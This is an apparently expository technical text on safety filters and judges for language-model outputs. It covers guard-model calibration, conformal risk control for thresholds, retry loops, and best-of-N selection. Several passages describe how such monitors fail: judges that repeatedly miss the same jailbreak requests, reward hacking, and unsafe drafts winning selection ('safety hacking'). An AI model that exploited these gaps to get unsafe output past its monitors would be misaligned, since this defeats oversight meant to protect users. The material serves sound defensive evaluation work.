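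A more lenient threshold might raise the miss rate to 10% and lower the false-alarm rate to 3%. In the original example, ten unsafe drafts would reach users instead of two, but needless rewrites would fall from 1,188 to 297. The stricter threshold prevents eight misses but causes 891 more needless rewrites, so it is the better choice only if a miss is more than about 111 times as bad as a needless rewrite. If 1,000 of the drafts were unsafe, the stricter threshold would prevent 80 misses and cause 810 more needless rewrites, and the break-even ratio would fall to about 10. False alarms do more harm in a system that refuses instead of rewriting, which favours a more lenient threshold.

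The same reasoning gives a rule for a single draft. If $p$ is the probability that the draft is unsafe, releasing it has an expected cost of $p\,C_{\text{miss}}$, and rewriting it has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_{\text{rewrite}}$. Rewriting is cheaper when

$$p > \frac{C_{\text{rewrite}}}{C_{\text{rewrite}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

If a miss is 50 times as bad as a needless rewrite, the system should rewrite any draft with more than a 1 in 51 (about 2%) chance of being unsafe. This assumes that rewriting always works. If rewriting fails on a fifth of unsafe drafts, it prevents less harm, and the cutoff rises to about 2.4%.

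### Can the score be read as a probability?

The cost rule works only if the score is calibrated, so that 0.02 really means a 2% risk. Researchers usually measure how far a judge falls short of this with the expected calibration error. They sort $N$ verdicts into $M$ groups by confidence, which is the probability the judge gives to its own verdict, and compare the average confidence in each group $B_m$ with the share of correct verdicts:

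$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}(B_m) - \text{confidence}(B_m)\big|$$

Suppose a judge gives 1,000 verdicts. Its confidence averages 97% on 800 of them, and 85% of those are correct. Its confidence averages 70% on the other 200, and 60% of those are correct. The calibration error is 0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 10 = 11.6 percentage points.

*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine guard models on 12 datasets. On four general datasets of answers, the average calibration error ranged from 11.4% for MD-Judge, the guard model used to evaluate ETA, to 28.0% for one of the HarmBench classifiers. Errors above 10% are usually considered poor. The models also tended to be overconfident. On a set of requests, Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard gave most of their verdicts with at least 90% confidence.

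If a guard model is overconfident, the cost rule can let through drafts that are too risky. Suppose the model gives a draft a 99% probability of being safe. The draft passes a cutoff of 2% risk. But if only 90% of drafts with that score are safe, the real risk is 10%, five times the cutoff.

The size of the error is uncertain. Llama Guard 3 had an error of 32.3% on BeaverTails answers in this study, but Jiang and colleagues measured 11.9% on the same dataset. Different test samples or ways of calculating confidence could explain the gap. An operator should measure the error on their own traffic before relying on either figure.

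The error also depends on which model wrote the answer. In a test with jailbreak prompts, Llama Guard's error was 10.5% on answers from Llama 2 and 49.4% on answers from Solar. WildGuard's error ranged from 9.2% on Qwen's answers to 37.3% on Koala's. An operator who replaces the main model therefore can't assume that the judge's scores still mean the same thing.

Some guard models also rely too much on the request. Liu and colleagues replaced answers with a single blank space, which can't be harmful. Llama Guard 3 gave the blank an average 62.9% probability of being safe after a safe request, but only 16.4% after an unsafe one. A score like this would trigger needless rewrites of safe answers to unsafe requests.

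Temperature scaling is a common way to reduce overconfidence. It divides the model's raw scores for "safe" and "unsafe" by a number $T$ before turning them into probabilities. If the two raw scores differ by 4, the model's confidence is 98%. With $T = 2$, the difference becomes 2 and the confidence falls to 88%. Scaling can make the model's confidence better match how often it is right, but it doesn't change the ranking of drafts, so it can't help the model tell safe drafts from unsafe ones.

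The researchers chose $T$ on XSTest and applied it to the other datasets. The average error on answers fell only from 24.0% to 22.0% for Llama Guard 3 and rose from 11.4% to 14.5% for MD-Judge. Choosing $T$ on data from the intended use may work better but requires labelled examples.

### Thresholds from a rubric or a validation set

An operator who can't trust the probabilities can tie the threshold to descriptions of harm or test several thresholds on labelled examples. *FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026, a different team from ETA's) compared these approaches. Its guard model, also called FlexGuard, rates the severity of text from 0 to 100.

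The rubric divides the score into five 20-point severity levels: benign, low, moderate, high and extreme. A strict operator flags text that scores 20 or more, a moderate one 40 or more, and a loose one 60 or more. An operator can instead label a small validation set according to their own policy, try every threshold from 0 to 100 and keep the one with the highest F1.

The paper calls the score "calibrated", but a score of 60 doesn't mean a 60% chance of harm. An LLM judge scored the training data, and the researchers rescaled those scores to agree with existing safe and unsafe labels. They mapped scores for safe examples to 0–40 and scores for unsafe ones to 40–100, so a 70 from the judge became 28 for an example labelled safe and 82 for one labelled unsafe.

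Annotators sorted 2,000 test answers into the five levels. The table gives F1 in percent. The researchers also tuned thresholds for the other guard models at each level of strictness and gave GPT-5 the rubric in its prompt.

| Judge and threshold | Strict | Moderate | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlexGuard, rubric | 75.8 | 83.2 | 77.0 |
| FlexGuard, validation set | 75.8 | 82.7 | 82.4 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, validation set | 69.2 | 81.2 | 79.5 |
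| WildGuard, validation set | 66.7 | 54.5 | 74.6 |
| Llama Guard 3, validation set | 66.7 | 70.5 | 69.7 |
| GPT-5, rubric in the prompt | 74.1 | 81.3 | 76.9 |

The validation set improved FlexGuard's result by more than five points at the loose level but made no real difference at the other two. The rubric thresholds are therefore a reasonable start for an operator without labelled data.

Some of the competing models' scores look like the result of failed tuning. Half of the test answers are benign, so flagging every answer at the strict level would give an F1 of 66.7%, exactly what WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 scored. At the moderate level, 37.5% of the answers count as unsafe, and flagging every answer would give 54.5%, which is what WildGuard scored. FlexGuard's lead over these two models at those levels is therefore weak evidence of how they would perform with a sensible threshold.

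It also shows a risk in tuning for F1 on a test set with many unsafe answers. Flagging everything works tolerably when half the answers are unsafe, but very badly when 1% are. F1 also doesn't account for how serious each kind of error is. An operator could instead use the same validation set to minimise total loss, with each error weighted by its seriousness, after reweighting the examples to match the base rate in real use.

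### A threshold with a guarantee

A threshold that did well on a validation set can do worse on new drafts, partly by chance. Conformal risk control accounts for this. The operator sets a limit $\alpha$, such as 1%, on the share of drafts that are both unsafe and released. The method then finds the most lenient threshold that should keep the share within this limit.

Feng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *CORA*, use the method to decide which actions an AI agent may take on a phone without asking, but the calculation is the same for text. It needs a calibration set of $n$ past drafts with scores and human labels. The system releases a draft when its risk score is at most $t$, and the operator chooses the largest $t$ for which

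$$\frac{(\text{unsafe calibration drafts with scores of at most } t) + 1}{n + 1} \le \alpha$$

With 999 calibration drafts and a budget of 1%, the numerator can be at most 10, which allows nine unsafe releases. The operator sorts the unsafe drafts from lowest to highest risk score and sets the threshold just below the tenth score.

The proof imagines that the next draft has already joined the calibration set.

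1. There are now $n+1$ drafts. Let $t^*$ be the most lenient threshold at which the unsafe releases make up no more than a share $\alpha$ of them.
2. Assume that the drafts are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. The new draft is then equally likely to be any of the $n+1$, so the probability that it is unsafe and released at $t^*$ is at most $\alpha$.
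3. The operator doesn't know the new draft's label, so the formula assumes the worst and counts it as an unsafe release. That is the reason for the added 1. The resulting threshold is either $t^*$ or stricter.
4. A stricter threshold never releases an unsafe draft that a more lenient one would have stopped, so the probability is still at most $\alpha$.

The score doesn't have to be a probability, and its zero point doesn't matter. The method therefore suits scalar reward models trained on comparisons, which don't determine a zero point. Even with no unsafe releases, the fraction is $1/(n+1)$, so a 1% budget requires at least 99 calibration drafts and a 0.1% budget at least 999.

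The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets and future drafts, according to the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024). An operator with an unlucky calibration set could therefore exceed the budget for as long as the threshold stays in place. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compares this with a stronger guarantee, under which the threshold meets the budget for, say, 95% of calibration sets. The stronger guarantee requires a stricter threshold. In the example with 999 drafts, an exact binomial calculation at 95% confidence allows four unsafe releases instead of nine.

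The budget is also a share of all drafts, not just the released ones. Feng and colleagues' formula divides by all proposed actions, although they write that a 1% budget keeps harmful actions to 1% of those the agent takes autonomously. If the agent carried out only half of its proposals autonomously, up to 2% of those actions could be harmful.

Calibrating the threshold can make a large practical difference. *Taming Variability* (Pang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used an LLM judge to grade answers to factual questions and compared fixed thresholds with calibrated ones. With a budget of 0.20, the error score, based on closeness to reference answers, was 46.5% lower for released answers than for withheld ones when the threshold was calibrated, and about 9% lower when it was fixed. With a budget of 0.01, the figures were 98.9% and 12.8%. The comparison doesn't show how many answers each threshold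 released, and a very strict threshold can get a good result by releasing only the easiest answers. It also concerns factual errors, so the gain for safety could be quite different.

An LLM judge that answers only "block" or "allow" has no score to calibrate. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) proposes searching for a better system prompt instead and certifying the resulting judge on held-out data. Prompts don't form a simple scale from lenient to strict, so step 4 of the proof doesn't apply, and the certification needs a different statistical test.

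### When releasing everything meets the budget

The guarantee can hold even when the filter adds no safety. Suppose only nine of the 999 calibration drafts are unsafe. Releasing every draft gives (9 + 1)/1,000 = 1%, which is within the budget. The main model therefore meets the target without a filter, and the method sets a threshold that never flags anything.

A smaller budget would force the filter to act, but the operator would have to know the base rate to choose it. It is more direct to limit the share of unsafe drafts that the judge misses. Schirmer and colleagues define the miss rate this way and count false alarms only among safe outputs. Under this definition, a filter that releases everything misses 100% of the unsafe drafts, however rare they are.

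This version needs many more labels, because only the unsafe calibration drafts count. With nine unsafe drafts, the lowest possible limit on the miss rate is 1/(9 + 1) = 10%, and the judge must catch all nine. A 1% limit requires at least 99 unsafe drafts. If 1% of drafts are unsafe, people would have to label about 9,900 drafts to find that many. Adding unsafe answers from a public benchmark would be quicker, but the guarantee would then cover drafts like those in the benchmark.

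A threshold can meet a limit on misses and still cause many false alarms. A judge that assigned scores at random could miss only 1% of unsafe drafts by flagging 99% of all drafts. *C-SafeGen* (2026), which uses conformal methods to bound the risk of text as a model writes it, warns that threshold-based filters can discard harmless answers.

Schirmer and colleagues' experiments show that the same statistical method can catch many more bad outputs with one scorer than with another. They limited false alarms and measured how many harmful outputs the monitor caught. On conversations in which people had tried to provoke harmful answers, a monitor using Llama Guard's scores stayed within the limits but always caught fewer than 80% of the harmful conversations. On another dataset, with a guard model trained for that kind of data, the monitor caught nearly all harmful outputs. In mathematics, with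 false alarms limited to about 30%, the monitor caught more than 90% of wrong solutions when it used a reward model that grades each step, and about half when it used the confidence of the model that wrote the solutions.

### Unsafe rewrites

Conformal risk control, as described so far, limits the number of unsafe drafts released. It doesn't cover unsafe rewrites, and the proof no longer holds if they are included.

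If a draft is safe but its rewrite would be harmful, a strict threshold causes harm by triggering the rewrite, while a lenient one releases the safe draft. This violates the assumption in Step 4 that a stricter threshold never makes things worse. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) proves that without this assumption, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum, whatever the budget.

The paper fixes this by replacing each loss with one that can only move in one direction as the threshold changes. For rewriting, any calibration draft with an unsafe rewrite counts as a failure at every threshold, even if the draft itself is safe. The guarantee then holds for the final answers. But if the rewriter produces unsafe text more often than the budget allows, no threshold will pass, and the operator has to improve the rewriter or block flagged drafts instead. People also have to label a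 rewrite of every calibration draft, including drafts the system would normally release.

### MultiRisk: a budget for interventions

MultiRisk, the method by Joshi and colleagues that checks several scores in order of priority, also builds on conformal risk control. The operator gives the action attached to each score a cost $V_j$ and a budget $\beta_j$. The thresholds must keep the average cost of each action within its budget:

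$$\mathbb{E}[V_j A_j] \le \beta_j$$

$A_j$ is 1 if the draft passes every earlier check and fails check $j$, and 0 otherwise. The budget therefore limits the resources the system uses on interventions but does not limit how many unsafe answers it releases.

Suppose the first action is to block the draft, each block counts as a loss of 1, and the loss budget is 0.05. With 999 calibration drafts, the strictest threshold the budget permits blocks the 49 drafts with the highest risk scores, because (49 + 1)/1,000 = 0.05. If 200 drafts are unsafe, at least 151 of them pass this check. If only five are unsafe, it still blocks at least 44 safe drafts. The method may help a provider limit refusals, but it gives users no assurance about safety.

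MultiRisk sets the thresholds one after another. Once the first is fixed, it finds the strictest second threshold within the second budget, and so on. The later calculations depend on thresholds that came from the same calibration data, which could invalidate the guarantee, so MultiRisk adds small safety margins to the earlier thresholds at each step. A simpler version, MultiRisk-Base, omits the margins and has no guarantee.

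Joshi and colleagues tested both versions on questions from PKU-SafeRLHF, answered by a version of Alpaca-7B. They used 500 answers for calibration and 500 for testing, and averaged the results over ten random splits. Two of the three risk scores came from Llama Guard 3. One averaged its probabilities for violent crime, indiscriminate weapons and self-harm, and the other averaged its probabilities for non-violent crime, defamation and privacy violations. The third score was perplexity, which measures how uncertain the language model was about its own words.

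All three actions replaced the answer with "Sorry, I can't answer that." The penalty for this refusal was its unhelpfulness, as scored by the reward model from Safe RLHF. The researchers raised each budget in turn from 10% to 50% of the maximum penalty. Average penalties stayed close to the budgets, and the two versions behaved almost identically. Both also achieved a lower "objective" than Learn Then Test, an older method that is more cautious because it corrects for testing many thresholds at once.

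The objective is the total unhelpfulness of the answers that the system releases unchanged. Blocking an answer removes it from that total, even if the user then gets a less helpful refusal, so a lower total doesn't show that users were better off overall. The experiment confirms that MultiRisk can keep three intervention costs near their targets, but it didn't measure how many unsafe answers got through, and it included no rewriting.

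### When no threshold can meet the target

Some targets are impossible without frequent interventions. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, calculates the minimum. If a share $\mu$ of drafts is unsafe and at most a share $\alpha$ of released drafts may be, the system must withhold at least

$$\frac{\mu - \alpha}{1 - \alpha}$$

of all drafts. With 5% unsafe drafts and a 1% target, that is 0.04/0.99, or about 4%. Out of 10,000 drafts, a perfect judge would withhold 404 of the 500 unsafe ones and release the other 96 along with the 9,500 safe drafts. A real judge must withhold more because some of its flags are wrong. The general formula replaces the 1 in the denominator with the largest possible loss, which is 1 when a draft is simply safe or unsafe.

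An operator can use this as a quick check before collecting a large calibration set. If the minimum is too high, a better threshold can't help, and the operator needs a safer main model or a less ambitious target.

Kotte tested certification on 716 combinations of models, datasets, confidence scores and targets. The tasks were structured, such as extracting names from text and answering factual questions, and none tested safety. At targets of 20% error or lower, the method certified 51 to 80 combinations, depending on the statistical bound. None of the certified combinations exceeded its target in the main test. Certification usually failed because the models made too many errors before any answers were withheld. On one set of factual questions, they were wrong 80% of the time, so a 10% target would have required withholding at least 78% of the answers.

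These results concern a strict guarantee, and a safety filter may start from a much lower error rate. But when the error rate is low, unsafe examples are rare and hard to collect.

### When future drafts differ from the calibration set

Every guarantee above assumes that future drafts are exchangeable with the calibration drafts. This holds if both are random samples from the same users and the same version of the chatbot. It fails if the chatbot opens to teenagers after calibration on adults, if the company replaces the main model, or if attackers learn what the judge misses. The rewriter creates a similar problem, since a guarantee calibrated on first drafts doesn't cover rewritten ones.

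In Kotte's experiments, the error rate exceeded the 10% target in 14 of 16 cases when thresholds calibrated on one dataset were used on another. The new datasets also had error rates of 40% to 84%, so recalibrating to meet the target would have meant withholding a large share of the answers. For safety judges, audits against human labels give more direct evidence of what happens when the material changes.

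If the mix of drafts changes but nothing else does, the operator can reweight the calibration set, as Feng and colleagues do for phone apps. Suppose banking apps account for 10% of the calibration actions but 30% of the actions in use. Each banking example then gets a weight of 3, and every other example a weight of 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. Reweighting works if actions within each kind of app are as risky as before and the judge scores them the same way. It can't correct for a new attack that makes harmful actions look safe.

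Otherwise, the operator needs new labels. Kotte describes a monitor that receives the correct label for every output, including the withheld ones, and stops releasing outputs when it can no longer certify the error rate. It met the target in all 16 cases. A method with labels only for released outputs can't offer the same guarantee under arbitrary changes, because those labels don't show what would happen if it released the others. For a chatbot, people therefore have to keep checking both the drafts that the system withheld and the answers that users received.

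## Theory and tests of selecting answers by an imperfect safety score

When a system uses a safety score only to flag unsafe drafts, it scores each draft once, so a judge that misses 5% of unsafe drafts lets 5% of them through. A system that picks a replacement scores several drafts and keeps one because it scored well. Each extra draft is another chance for the judge to make a mistake, and if it overrates a bad draft, the system is more likely to keep that draft. Most studies of best-of-N nevertheless assume an accurate judge, according to *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025). In this section, a high safety score or reward means a better answer, and a high cost means a more harmful one.

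### Retrying until a draft passes

The simplest way to select is to write drafts until one passes and release that one. Suppose the judge misses 5% of unsafe drafts and flags 10% of safe ones by mistake. If a share $u$ of the drafts is unsafe, the unsafe share of released answers is

$$\frac{0.05u}{0.05u + 0.90(1-u)}$$

With 30% unsafe drafts, this is 0.015/0.645, or about 2%. With 95% unsafe drafts, perhaps because a jailbreak has worked, it is 0.0475/0.0925, or about 51%. The judge is equally accurate in both cases, but safe drafts are so rare in the second that the system goes through about 11 drafts on average, and the search is slightly more likely to end with an unsafe draft that the judge missed than with a safe one.

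A limit on the number of drafts reduces this risk. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the chance of releasing a correct answer when an imperfect judge checks up to $N$ drafts. The same formula works for unsafe answers. If a draft passes with probability $s$, and is both unsafe and passed with probability $b$, the chance of releasing an unsafe answer is

$$\frac{b}{s}\big(1 - (1-s)^N\big)$$

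For the request with 95% unsafe drafts, $b$ is 0.0475 and $s$ is 0.0925.

| Drafts allowed | Unsafe answer released | Safe answer released | Nothing released |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8% | 4.5% | 90.8% |
| 5 | 19.7% | 18.7% | 61.6% |
| 10 | 31.9% | 30.2% | 37.9% |
| 20 | 44.0% | 41.7% | 14.4% |
| No limit | 51.4% | 48.6% | 0% |

Whether the extra drafts are worthwhile depends on how bad an unsafe answer is. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) calculates that, for programs checked by tests, the best number of samples is zero for almost all models if a wrong answer does ten times as much harm as a right one does good.

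A request whose drafts are repeatedly flagged is also more likely to be a jailbreak. Suppose 1% of requests are jailbreaks, for which 95% of drafts are unsafe, and the rest are ordinary requests, for which 1% of drafts are unsafe. If the first draft passes, it has about a 0.1% chance of being unsafe. If three drafts fail and the fourth passes, the chance is about 20%, because most requests that fail three times are jailbreaks. An operator could therefore use a stricter threshold after each failure, or stop early and refuse.

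### When the judge's errors repeat

These calculations assume that every draft for a given request has the same chance of being unsafe, independently of the other drafts. They also assume that the judge's error rates are the same for every request and that its errors are independent across drafts.

An estimate based on the average unsafe rate can be too low when some requests are much riskier than others. Suppose 30% of drafts are unsafe overall, but the rate is 95% for a tenth of the requests and about 23% for the rest. With unlimited retries, 6.6% of released answers are unsafe, almost three times the 2.3% expected if every request had the average rate. Iyengar found a similar effect in mathematics. Llama 3 8B Instruct solved problems 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, it would have solved 96% of them at least once in ten tries. It solved only 61%, because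 it almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

The judge may also repeat its mistakes on drafts for the same request. Suppose that, for the earlier request type with 95% unsafe drafts, the judge passes every unsafe draft on 5% of requests and catches every one on the rest. Its overall miss rate is still 5%, but only about 4.8% of released answers are unsafe, compared with 51% when its errors are independent. The retry loop is much safer on average because no unsafe draft passes for most requests. For the remaining 5%, though, users nearly always get an unsafe answer, and an attacker who finds such a request can reuse it.

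Real judges probably fall between these cases, and they may be less accurate on the hard requests, which matter most. If the judge misses 20% of unsafe drafts on those requests instead of 5%, the unsafe share of released answers rises from 51% to 81%.

Adding more judges helps less if they make the same mistakes. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, a third of the wrong answers passed at least six of eight LLM judges. Iyengar shows that a majority vote makes accepted answers less reliable, given enough drafts, if it increases wrong acceptances by a larger factor than right ones. Suppose each judge has an 80% chance of passing any of the same 6% of unsafe drafts, and never passes the rest. One judge passes 4.8% of unsafe drafts, but the majority of a large panel passes nearly all of the 6%, or about 1.25 times as many. If one judge passes 90% of safe drafts, a panel can increase that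 by a factor of at most 1.11. The panel therefore raises the unsafe share of released answers. Majority voting among the LLM judges increased wrong acceptances by the larger factor on MATH-500, but not on GPQA, a set of science questions.

### Choosing the draft with the highest score

Best-of-N depends on the score being accurate among the highest-scoring drafts, whereas an alarm depends on it being accurate near the threshold. On average, the higher-scoring of two drafts falls at the 67th percentile of scores, and the highest-scoring of 100 falls at the 99th. A reward model can therefore rank most drafts correctly and still select a bad one if it scores a few unusual drafts too high.

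This problem is called over-optimization or reward hacking. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the proxy reward, which is the reward model's score, from the true reward, which is the quality the operator wants. Under the paper's definition, hacking occurs when stronger selection moves the selected answers steadily further from the model's usual output and keeps raising the average proxy reward, but lowers the average true reward. The hacking threshold is the point where the average true reward starts to fall.

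To analyse best-of-N, Khalaf and colleagues replace each proxy score with its percentile $u$, from 0 to 1. All $N$ drafts fall below $u$ with probability $u^N$, so the winner's percentile has density $N u^{N-1}$. If $r(u)$ is the true reward at percentile $u$, the average true reward of the winner is

$$f(N) = \int_0^1 r(u)\, N u^{N-1}\, du$$

Suppose $r(u) = u - \tfrac{1}{2}u^{20}$. True reward then rises with the score over the lowest 89% of the scale and falls over the rest. The integral gives $f(N) = N/(N+1) - N/(2(N+20))$.

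| Drafts | Winner's average percentile | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.476 |
| 8 | 89% | 0.746 |
| 100 | 99% | 0.573 |
| No limit | 100% | 0.500 |

The best choice is eight drafts, although the proxy reward continues to rise after that.

Khalaf and colleagues predict the effect of adding drafts from the slope of the true reward at the two ends of the score scale. If the true reward rises with the score at both ends, more drafts always improve quality. If it falls at both ends, more drafts always lower quality. If it rises at the bottom but falls at the top, as in the example, quality improves and then declines. If it falls at the bottom but rises at the top, quality declines early and recovers later, which they call reward grokking. An operator can tell from the slope at the top whether quality must eventually fall, because with enough drafts the selected answer always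 comes from there.

The paper's main theorem is too strong in claiming that average true reward has at most one turning point, whatever the shape of $r$. Suppose answers are safe only if they score between the 50th and 80th percentiles or in the top 0.1%. Best-of-N then returns a safe answer 30% of the time with one draft, 39% with two, 3% with 20 and 63% with 1,000. Average true reward therefore rises, falls and rises again, which makes two turning points. The theorem's conclusion holds for best-of-N if the true reward has a single peak as the score increases.

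### Finding a safer number of drafts

Khalaf and colleagues propose HedgeTune, which looks for the number of drafts where $f$ stops rising. It needs a sample of answers with both proxy and true rewards, and it solves

$$\int_0^1 r(u)\,(1 + N\ln u)\,u^{N-1}\,du = 0$$

For a safety filter, the true rewards could come from human labels or a more accurate judge that is too expensive to run on every draft. An operator should also use the sample to calculate $f(N)$ for every number of drafts under consideration, because the curve can have several turning points and a solution to the equation might be a low point instead of a peak.

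HedgeTune can also adjust soft best-of-N, which picks a draft at random but favours high scores. A draft with score $R_i$ is chosen with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda R_i}$. When $\lambda$ is 0, every draft has an equal chance, and as $\lambda$ grows, the method approaches ordinary best-of-N. A third option, Best-of-Poisson, runs ordinary best-of-N with a random number of drafts, so the operator only has to set the average number.

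A test of soft best-of-N used 60,000 answers to one prompt. The proxy and true rewards were identical except among the highest-scoring answers, where a higher proxy reward meant a lower true reward. When this reversal affected only the top 5% and there were at least about 50 drafts, tuned soft best-of-N achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N.

A more realistic test used 800 prompts with 12,600 answers each. AlpacaRM, a reward model trained on human preferences, provided the true rewards, and small reward models trained to imitate its preferences served as proxies. In some runs, the researchers made 25% of the training preferences wrong to imitate disagreement between annotators. True reward declined in some of these runs, but tuning kept it near its peak. When the proxy always opposed the true reward, the best setting was no selection.

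These experiments tested general reward models, not safety judges, and no people rated the answers. The best number of drafts, like a calibrated threshold, may change if the main model or its users change.

### A safety filter followed by a reward model

Many systems use one model to reject unsafe drafts and a reward model to choose the best of those that pass. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, show how this can fail when the filter passes a few unsafe drafts, because the reward model may give the highest scores to those drafts. They call it "safety hacking" when the selected answer passes the filter but is unsafe.

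The risk depends on how the two groups of passing drafts score. Choose a reward level $t$. Let $\Psi_A$ be the probability that a draft is safe, passes the filter and has a reward above $t$. Let $\Psi_B$ be the same for an unsafe draft. If no safe passing draft scores above $t$ and at least one unsafe one does, the system must release an unsafe answer. The chance of this is

$$(1-\Psi_A)^N - (1-\Psi_A-\Psi_B)^N$$

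The first term is the probability that no safe passing draft exceeds $t$. The second is the probability that no passing draft, safe or unsafe, exceeds $t$. For any $t$, the true probability of safety hacking is at least the first term minus the second.

Suppose 1% of drafts are unsafe, pass the filter and score higher than any safe draft can. Then $\Psi_A$ is 0 and $\Psi_B$ is 0.01, and the formula gives the chance of selecting an unsafe draft as 1% with one draft, 63% with 100 and 99% with 500. If the same filter were used once as an alarm, it would let through an unsafe draft 1% of the time.

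Wachi and colleagues prove that the probability of selecting an unsafe draft approaches 100% if many unsafe passing drafts, but almost no safe ones, exceed some reward level, which may rise with $N$. Formally, $N\Psi_A$ must approach 0 while $N\Psi_B$ grows without limit. Rewards for the unsafe group must therefore extend further at the top, but unsafe drafts don't have to outscore every possible safe draft.

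Low average error does not prevent this. For example, a model might have only two possible answers, a safe one and an unsafe one that appears once in 1,000 drafts. The filter narrowly passes the unsafe answer, and the reward model scores it slightly higher than the safe one. The root-mean-square error of the safety scores is only about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, yet with 3,000 drafts, the system releases the unsafe answer 95% of the time.

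A simulation shows why the top scores matter. In it, 39% of drafts were safe and passed the filter, 1% were unsafe and passed, and the filter rejected the rest. Safe drafts had higher true rewards, but the reward model's errors were five times as large for the unsafe drafts that passed. Safety hacking rose from 2.3% with one draft to 99.96% with 8,192. When the researchers made the errors equally large in both groups, safety hacking instead fell as drafts were added, reaching zero by 32.

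### How large is the effect in language models?

Wachi and colleagues tested the idea on 714 harmful prompts, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to generate 256 answers to each. An answer passed if Llama Guard 3 gave it a safety score of at least 0.95. The Beaver reward model from Safe RLHF then chose among the answers that passed. A HarmBench classifier provided the final safety labels.

The share of released answers that were unsafe rose from 9.1% with one draft to 13.4% with 256. Choosing at random among the passing drafts did not produce a similar rise. When the researchers replaced Beaver with Skywork, another reward model, and kept everything else the same, the share fell to 6.8%.

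The difference came from how the reward models ranked the drafts. With 256 drafts, both systems released an unsafe answer 1.6% of the time because no safe draft had passed. In 11.7% of cases, Beaver also ranked an unsafe draft first when a safe one was available, compared with 5.3% for Skywork. One likely reason is that Beaver was trained only on comparisons of helpfulness, so it may give high scores to detailed answers to harmful requests.

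A second guard model, ShieldGemma, gave a similar result with Beaver. The unsafe share rose from 12.1% to 14.8%. Extra drafts also reduced the share of prompts for which no draft passed, from 14.2% to 1.3%. If those prompts count as safe, the share of all prompts that got an unsafe answer rose from about 10% to 15%.

These increases are far smaller than in the simulation, even with 256 drafts, and the HarmBench classifier also flags some harmless answers, as in Eiras and colleagues' test. If it tends to flag the same kind of detailed answer that Beaver prefers, labeling errors could account for some of the rise. The experiment also used only harmful prompts. But the Skywork result suggests that an operator should check the reward model as well as the filter, because replacing the reward model halved the unsafe share with the same filter.

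### Limiting how strongly the system selects

Wachi and colleagues propose constrained pessimistic sampling (cPes), which chooses at random among passing drafts and gives higher-scoring ones more weight. The weight for a draft with reward $r_i$ is

$$w_i = \max\left(0, \frac{r_i - \lambda}{\beta}\right)$$

The operator chooses $\beta$, and the system sets $\lambda$ so that the weights average 1. Suppose three drafts pass with rewards of 1, 2 and 3. With $\beta = 1$, $\lambda$ is 1 and the weights are 0, 1 and 2, so the system chooses the drafts with probabilities of 0%, 33% and 67%. With $\beta = 4$, $\lambda$ is −2 and the probabilities are 25%, 33% and 42%. Best-of-N would always choose the third draft.

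The method also restricts rewards to a fixed range $R$, so one extreme score can't dominate. *Reward Shaping for Inference-Time Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) likewise finds that bounding the reward model reduces reward hacking.

If a share $\kappa$ of passing drafts is unsafe, the chance that cPes selects an unsafe one is at most

$$\kappa + \sqrt{\frac{R}{\beta}\,\kappa(1-\kappa)}$$

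This limit does not depend on the number of drafts. It concerns true safety, but to use it an operator must know $\kappa$, which requires reliable labels for drafts that passed the filter. It can also be very loose. In the simulation, $\kappa$ was 2.5%, $R$ was 4 and $\beta$ was 1, so the limit was about 34%, while the actual rate stayed between 1.5% and 2.4%.

A smaller $\beta$ makes the method more like best-of-N. With 8,192 drafts, the simulated rate rose to 4.2% at $\beta = 0.1$ and 15.2% at $\beta = 0.02$. But weaker selection was less safe in the language-model test with Skywork, where cPes released unsafe answers 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for best-of-N. Skywork usually ranked safe answers higher, so choosing partly at random lost some of that benefit.

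The theory also requires independent drafts, so it does not cover methods such as TPO, where the language model uses the scores of earlier drafts to write new ones. Wachi and colleagues suggest that such methods could exploit a filter's errors more strongly, but they did not test this.

### Guarantees about an average cost

A system can also combine helpfulness and safety in one score. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, subtract a penalty from the reward:

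$$r_\lambda(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\, c(x,y)$$

Here $c$ is the score from a cost model and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose one draft has a reward of 2.0 and a cost of 1.0, and another has a reward of 1.2 and a cost of −0.5. With $\lambda = 0$, the first draft has the higher total. With $\lambda = 0.6$, the totals are 1.4 and 1.5, so the second draft ranks first.

The method, called LARA, uses a small set of prompts to choose $\lambda$. The operator sets a limit on the average cost, and the system samples several answers to each prompt. A higher $\lambda$ lowers the average cost of the selected answers, so a binary search can find the smallest $\lambda$ that meets the limit.

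The guarantee covers only the learned cost. If the cost model gives dangerous advice a low cost, LARA counts that advice as safe. The limit also applies only to the average cost, so nine answers with a cost of −1 and one with +8 would meet a limit of 0. A second theorem establishes that, under certain conditions, the estimated $\lambda$ is close to the best value if the sample is large enough, but it does not cover errors in the cost model.

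Even the guarantee about average cost strictly applies only to an idealised system that scales each answer's original probability in proportion to $e^{r_\lambda/\beta}$, where $\beta$ limits how far the system departs from the original model. Best-of-N only approximates this system, but in the researchers' tests with two 3-billion-parameter models, the calibrated penalty brought best-of-N's average cost to about the chosen limit. For methods that score each token, Chittepu and colleagues describe the penalty as a heuristic without an exact guarantee.

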